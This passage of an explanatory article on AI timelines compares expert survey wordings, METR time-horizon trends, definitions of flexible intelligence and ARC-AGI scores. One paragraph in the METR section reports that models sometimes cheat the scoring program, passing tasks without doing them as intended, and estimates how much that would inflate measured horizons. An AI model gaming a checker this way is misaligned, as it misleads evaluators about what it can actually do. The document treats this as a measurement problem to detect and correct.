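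The gap already appears in the raw answers, so the curves and the averaging didn't produce it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50.

### Possible explanations

The FAOL question is about feasibility, not deployment as Sarma and colleagues assume, but respondents may have considered adoption anyway. Even if they all did, and allowed two to four decades for it, as long as American factories took to benefit from electricity, that would explain only part of the 69-year gap.

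Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people dating FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. On average, respondents in the fixed-years format gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the two are the same event and disruption is the only reason for the difference, respondents must think the chance of science continuing undisrupted for ten years is at most 6.0/18.3, or about a third. That would mean they see at least a two-thirds chance of a major disruption to science within a decade. Some AI researchers may believe this, but it is very unlikely to be the typical view.

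Physical work seems a more promising explanation at first, but the survey answers don't fit it well. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. A respondent might associate "task" with writing code or answering questions and "occupation" with plumbing. However, the FAOL respondents also had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automatable, and most of the common answers weren't manual jobs. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39).

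Respondents' answers about specific tasks are consistent with this. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, but to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. If researchers expected intellectual work to be automated last, remembering to include physical work shouldn't have made their FAOL forecasts much later. It may have had some effect, because healthcare jobs are often physical and the survey's own examples included surgeons and lorry drivers.

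A more important effect of those examples might be that they made respondents spend several minutes thinking about difficult cases before dating FAOL. Respondents first had to say when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable, and then name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. HLMI respondents had no such preparation before being asked about "every task", and many of them may have thought about typical tasks rather than the hardest ones.

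This could make a large difference. Suppose there are ten difficult occupations, each with an independent 93% chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all ten are automatable is only about 48%. The true figure would be higher because the chances would be strongly correlated: a breakthrough that automates one difficult job would help with others. But somebody who pictures a typical task and answers 93% has still answered an easier question than the one in the survey. If this is what happened, the later FAOL date may be more carefully considered, even though people usually quote the HLMI date.

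The word "task" may also encourage people to think of AI as automating a gradually growing share of work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey, the median participant thought that 21.5% of human tasks could already be automated, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. At that rate of about four percentage points a year, AI could do all of them after another ten years. Someone who reasons this way would give a fairly early date for HLMI. Asking about the last occupation to be automated makes it harder to assume that the final few per cent will be as easy as the rest.

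Finally, different people probably answered the two questions, so no respondent would have noticed a conflict between the answers or had to resolve it. Asking everyone both questions would probably shrink the gap, but we can't tell in advance which date people would move towards, or whether they would be right to do so.

I expect the lead-in questions and the narrow reading of "task" to explain most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but neither effect has been isolated. An easy experiment would be to ask about FAOL without the list of occupations, and to put that list before the HLMI question. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still considers it unclear why the gap is so large.

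### Pooling the two questions

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event in different words, there is little reason to treat either date as the main result. But articles citing the 2023 survey seem to report the earlier date, HLMI, much more often. Adamczewski looked at 20 such articles and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL, though this is a small sample.

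He therefore combined the questions into a single forecast. He gave them equal weight, used his more flexible curves and, in each year, took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. The table compares his result with the two separate forecasts, which he recalculated using the original method. (His version of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published figure.)

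| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date falls between the other two, as expected. But the pooled 80% date is earlier than both, which is a result of switching from the mean to the median and couldn't have come from mixing the two sets of answers alone. A minority who think the milestone is almost impossible hold the mean probability down for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are, so it reaches 80% much sooner. It also starts lower, because a few people's very high early probabilities no longer pull it up.

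Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend and which gives more weight to extreme views. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, whereas an ordinary average gives about 5%. But a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result, and many respondents gave such answers. The choice between the mean and the median matters far more here than the choice of curve, and there is no agreed way to make it.

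He has moderate confidence in pooling the questions. One of his arguments is that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though they also differ a lot. This argument isn't quite conclusive, because those two formats ask about the same milestone, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and only one of them assumes that science continues undisrupted. If some respondents had different events in mind for HLMI and FAOL, then 2073 isn't a forecast of either, but it is still a useful correction for anyone who has seen only the HLMI date.

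Adamczewski also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. A quarter put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of this spread comes from mixing different wordings, and he accepts that one could call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. Respondents don't seem to realise how wide the spread is. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

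### Surveys with other wordings

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that used a looser definition than AI Impacts. The researchers asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do currently, without mentioning cost. The combined forecast reached 50% by 2060, which is almost identical to the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022, although a less demanding milestone should get an earlier date if respondents were paying close attention to definitions. The researchers contacted some of the 2016 respondents again as well as new people, and the new group's views were similar to those that AI Impacts had found in 2016.

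Relaxing "every task" to "almost every task" made no visible difference to the forecasts, while changing "task" to "occupation" added more than half a century. The definitions would suggest the opposite, since an exception for a few hard tasks could bring the milestone forward by decades, and FAOL should be no harder to reach than HLMI. Respondents seem to react more to the picture a question brings to mind than to its exact conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys had different samples and took place in different years.

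Newer surveys with easier definitions give much earlier dates, but they also have different respondents. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a 2025 forecasting survey that defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The median forecast was 2030. People who choose to fill in a survey like this probably follow AI closely and may expect faster progress than the average researcher, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from leaving out physical work.

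The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This definition combines human-level AI with flexible AI, but it requires only a wide range of tasks, not all of them. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. A system could also meet this definition and still be worse than people at thousands of tasks, so the results don't show that researchers have brought their HLMI date forward from 2042 to about 2030.

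The effect of wording can easily be larger than the gap between two milestones. Scott Alexander's median gap between AGI and genius-level AI, for instance, is only four years, while the latest gap between HLMI and FAOL is 56 years, even though they are supposed to be almost the same milestone. If someone compared a date of 2098 for human-level AI with another group's forecast of superintelligence by 2060, superintelligence would seem to arrive 38 years before human-level AI. If they used 2042 instead, it would seem to arrive 18 years after.

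## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete

Survey answers depend heavily on how respondents interpret the question. Another way to forecast human-level AI is to measure what existing systems can do and extend the trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calls this the model's time horizon. If the trend continues, AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks between mid-2027 and mid-2029. That would not amount to human-level AI, because software is only one kind of work and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

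### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

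An AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that gives it tools. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, showing how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the logarithm of task length for the fit, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, so each doubling of length cuts the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

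An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is taken as 16 hours, a logistic curve through both points gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. This is only an illustration, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

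The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an AI system has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails.

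METR focuses on task length because agents often have the knowledge and skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes. The paper also found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A long task in this sense is one whose steps depend on each other. Debugging a complicated system qualifies because each repair reveals a new fault, so the work can't easily be split up, whereas solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

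### The trend so far

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019.

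Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

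The rate of growth is much better established than the horizon of any one model. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the longest tasks in the original set took people 16 hours, and in May 2026 it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, but timing people on them is expensive because each attempt at a month-long task takes a skilled professional a month, and some attempts fail.

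The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the online forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in those timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might also affect the doubling time.

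### Extending the trend to a one-month task

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is a long way off should reconsider once AI can complete multiweek software projects without help, so a working month, about 167 hours, is a reasonable target. Reaching it from the current horizon of 16 hours at 50% success would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take 13 to 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 22 months if it doubles every 196 days.

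The 80% horizon has further to go. Getting from 3.1 hours to 167 takes about 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate and 37 at the slower one. If we count from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in roughly June 2027 at the faster rate or March 2028 at the slower one, and the 80% horizon in roughly April 2028 or June 2029. The four dates differ only because of the success rate and the assumed speed of progress.

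The next table gives the waiting times for shorter and longer targets too.

| Success rate and starting horizon | Target task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 16 hours | One week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 50%, from 16 hours | One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 22 months |
| 50%, from 16 hours | One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 45 months |
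| 80%, from 3.1 hours | One week (40 hours) | 3.7 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 80%, from 3.1 hours | One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 37 months |
| 80%, from 3.1 hours | One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months | 60 months |

The November figures are close to the faster rate. At one doubling every four months, 16 hours in May would become about 45 hours in November, and METR's estimate was about a week, or 40 working hours. A month-long task is two more doublings away, which would take seven to eight months at the new rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

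Uncertainty about the starting point can change the forecast as much as the choice of target. If the horizon doubles every four months, extrapolating from the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a one-month horizon after 20 months, while extrapolating from the top gives it after five.

The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself rises. METR didn't try fitting an S-curve, because there was no sign of a slowdown and an S-curve looks exponential at first. Small differences in the early data could therefore imply very different ceilings, so the past trend is not much help in judging when growth will level off.

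Short-term predictions have missed in both directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was only two or three hours. About six months later, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours.

### What a forecasting panel expected

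The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% horizon from a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the superforecasters and 3 among the public.

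On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes. In less than three weeks, the horizon had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and come within 18 minutes of the experts' forecast.

The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. All three dates are later than the trend implies. Even starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts apparently expected a sharp slowdown, since their medians imply a little over one doubling in the last eight months of 2026 and then at least three years for a little over one more. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or on the supply of suitable training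 tasks, but the data up to the time of the forecasts showed none.

### From software tasks to human-level work

METR doesn't claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do an eight-hour day's work. It times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project may be much faster. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that the graph covers only software. He doubts that Mythos Preview, which has a 16-hour horizon, could watch a two-hour film that nobody had seen before and discuss its plot sensibly.

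METR replies that other fields are following similar trends from different starting levels. It estimated horizons in areas such as self-driving and using a computer's ordinary interface, and again found roughly exponential growth, though much of the data was weaker than for software. If AI's horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the faster rate. These trends are good reason to think that success in software has some bearing on other work. However, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A strict definition of human-level AI, such as the HLMI of Grace and colleagues, depends on the slowest field, and nobody has measured a trend for every field.

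Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own peers, and he lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

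One reason to expect the difference between tidy and messy work to last is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate trial, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI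 expects of its employees.

Cheating could make horizons look too long. Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. But suppose a model passes 60% of tasks of some length, and a sixth of those passes are unnoticed cheats, so its real success rate is 50%. On a curve as steep as the one for Mythos Preview, its measured horizon would be about 1.6 times its true horizon. That is less than one doubling, so it would shift a forecast by only a few months unless cheating became more common as models improved.

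The gap between benchmarks and actual work may be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures Google and OpenAI published on their own internal tasks. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon, based on the models' scores on other benchmarks, were 41 and 33 times as long.

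Some of this gap probably arises because METR and the company researchers measure time differently. Naam notes that a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR pays. If company researchers estimate how long a task would take someone who knows the project, a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about four and three. The rest could be because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks.

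A fixed gap would only push back the forecast date. Going from 16 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes 9.3 doublings, or just over three years at one every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. If the horizon on real tasks doubled only every eight months, a month-long task would be more than six years away, however well models did on the benchmark.

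Progress looks better at a lower level of reliability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. So AI may be getting better at long tasks in real work while making slower progress towards doing short ones dependably. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to follow much the same trend as at 50%, because its 50% and 80% trends are so similar, but it measured both on tidy tasks.

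Witkin's conclusion is too strong. The benchmark tracks the ability to keep a long piece of work on course, which matters in most jobs, and the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Sarma and colleagues more cautiously recommend following time horizons alongside other indicators. The benchmark is good evidence about when AI will match skilled people at well-specified software work. It's much weaker evidence about when AI will reach human level in general, because that also depends on how far AI lags in other fields and whether the gap between its performance on the benchmark and in real work closes.

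Time horizons reveal little about flexible AI, since a model may succeed because it was trained on similar problems. They also don't show that runaway progress has begun. That would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, as it did from 185 days in 2024 to about 110 on the latest estimate. Some models of AI research use the horizon to estimate when AI could take over that research, but a faster trend alone doesn't show whether the progress came from AI or from developers spending more on training.

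## How flexibility is defined and tested

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks but scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, most of which people can work out within minutes. Its training included a great deal of programming, but the games were new to it. A measure of flexibility should distinguish a system's existing knowledge from its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but they disagree about which tasks should count and whether to test learning directly.

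### Universal intelligence

The broadest proposal counts every task that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. They turned this into a formula:

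$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its weighted rewards.

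The measure has to weight environments, because infinitely many of them can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers just as well and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well on their measure.

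Specialised systems score badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter concluded that it would score lower than a crude program that records which action paid best after each observation and usually repeats it. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

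Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights are also a poor match for human work. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below it. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which is far too short to describe an office job. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weighting.

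A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a long program, but in this formula ten extra bits cut a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable behaviour, however foolish, there is a language in which it scores close to the maximum. Such a language gives most of the weight to an environment where rewards stop permanently as soon as the agent departs from that behaviour. The choice of language can also make AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to be perfectly intelligent, score close to the minimum. Hutter himself invented AIXI and co-invented the measure.

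Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others, which uses the measure only as a loose guide. The report suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. It adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the method for training a model, not with the finished model. A finished model may know a great deal and still be slow to learn anything new.

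### Learning efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains relative to its experience and the knowledge built into it. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A program whose developers had programmed in the winning strategy would show little intelligence, even if it never lost.

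The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds on this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to flexible AI but adds a human standard.

The definition is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear how to measure what they already know. A model may have been trained on a large part of the internet before it tries a new game, and a person may have played video games for twenty years. The foundation tries to avoid this problem with tests that rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, or that a shape has an inside and an outside. The tasks contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. If this works, more training text shouldn't help much, and any difference in scores should come from how well the test-taker learns.

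### Grades and profiles

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance and generality separately. The lowest of its five performance levels, "emerging", is for systems that roughly match an unskilled person. The other four compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. At each level, a system can be narrow or general. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, while the AGI that Genewein and colleagues have in mind is competent and general.

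The paper has only two grades of generality, and it left the choice of tests to later work. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that did well on everything except learning would be hard to classify.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues later proposed a much more detailed list of what to test. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different tests correlate. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear on one standard list. The remaining ten domains each count for 10% of the total score.

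| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

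The total more than doubled in the two and a half years between the two models, but the parts of the profile that test learning most directly didn't improve. To score on long-term memory storage, a system has to retain new information from recent experience, such as a person it met yesterday. To score on adaptation, it has to sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on both. Adaptation counts for only 1% of the total, so a system could reach 99% without being able to do the card-sorting task.

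The total score therefore measures breadth better than it measures flexibility. The same is true of questions on forecasting platforms that require one system to pass several different tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

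*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. It compares ways of averaging the ten domain scores, some of which penalise weaknesses more heavily than others. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero on that measure, making them equally far from AGI. That seems too harsh as a measure of progress, but it makes sense for jobs in which one missing ability makes the others useless.

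The meaning of a full score is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as mastery of all ten domains, which many people with degrees don't have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. A person who needed that much help would not seem very adaptable.

### The ARC-AGI tests

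The best-known tests of flexibility are the ARC-AGI series, which began with Chollet's 2019 paper. A task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average.

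*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores on ARC stayed below 20% until 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% with a program that searched through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, a system that kept training on each task's examples during the test scored 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also scored much higher than earlier language models.

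The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its tasks often combine several rules or require applying them in a particular order. People take about five minutes per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. The foundation treats scores below 5% as little more than noise. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%.

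ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or explanation of how to win. It has to experiment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level teaches the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them in harder ways. The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 that the foundation keeps for competitions.

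The score compares the player's actions with those of a typical person who completed the same level for the first time. The foundation divides the person's number of actions by the player's and squares the result, so an AI system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. To limit costs, official tests stop a model after five times the human number of actions. A system that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%, so the 0.5% at launch means that models were failing almost all the levels, not just taking too many actions to finish them.

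The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. For the second version, it similarly kept tasks that at least two people had solved. The average visitor to its testing centre would score less than 100%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same basic conditions in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading AI benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. If we count Astra's other result, 99.9%, a model reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 in about six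 months.

### What the software contributes

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it can use features designed by its developer. For Astra, the software preserved hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that the model could build on earlier work. The next table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort.

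| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrects a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over 7.8%.

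OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that these features matter. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under official conditions. If the features also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the semi-private games, it would reach about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%. So the software can't explain the whole improvement.

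Whether the software makes the improvement less impressive depends on what it does. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation described an experiment in which researchers studied three of the public games and then built harnesses. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without help and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls. But the researchers had supplied much of the strategy, and it didn't carry over to a different kind of game.

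The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It mainly preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the 99.9% as a result for the model and software together. The Standard score is still informative because deciding what to write down is part of handling an unfamiliar task.

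The more recent *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level using the vendor's own harness. This result needs more caution because the vendor is describing its own product. A high score also means little if it comes from the public games, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on those by replaying moves that people made.

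### New ability or practice on similar tasks?

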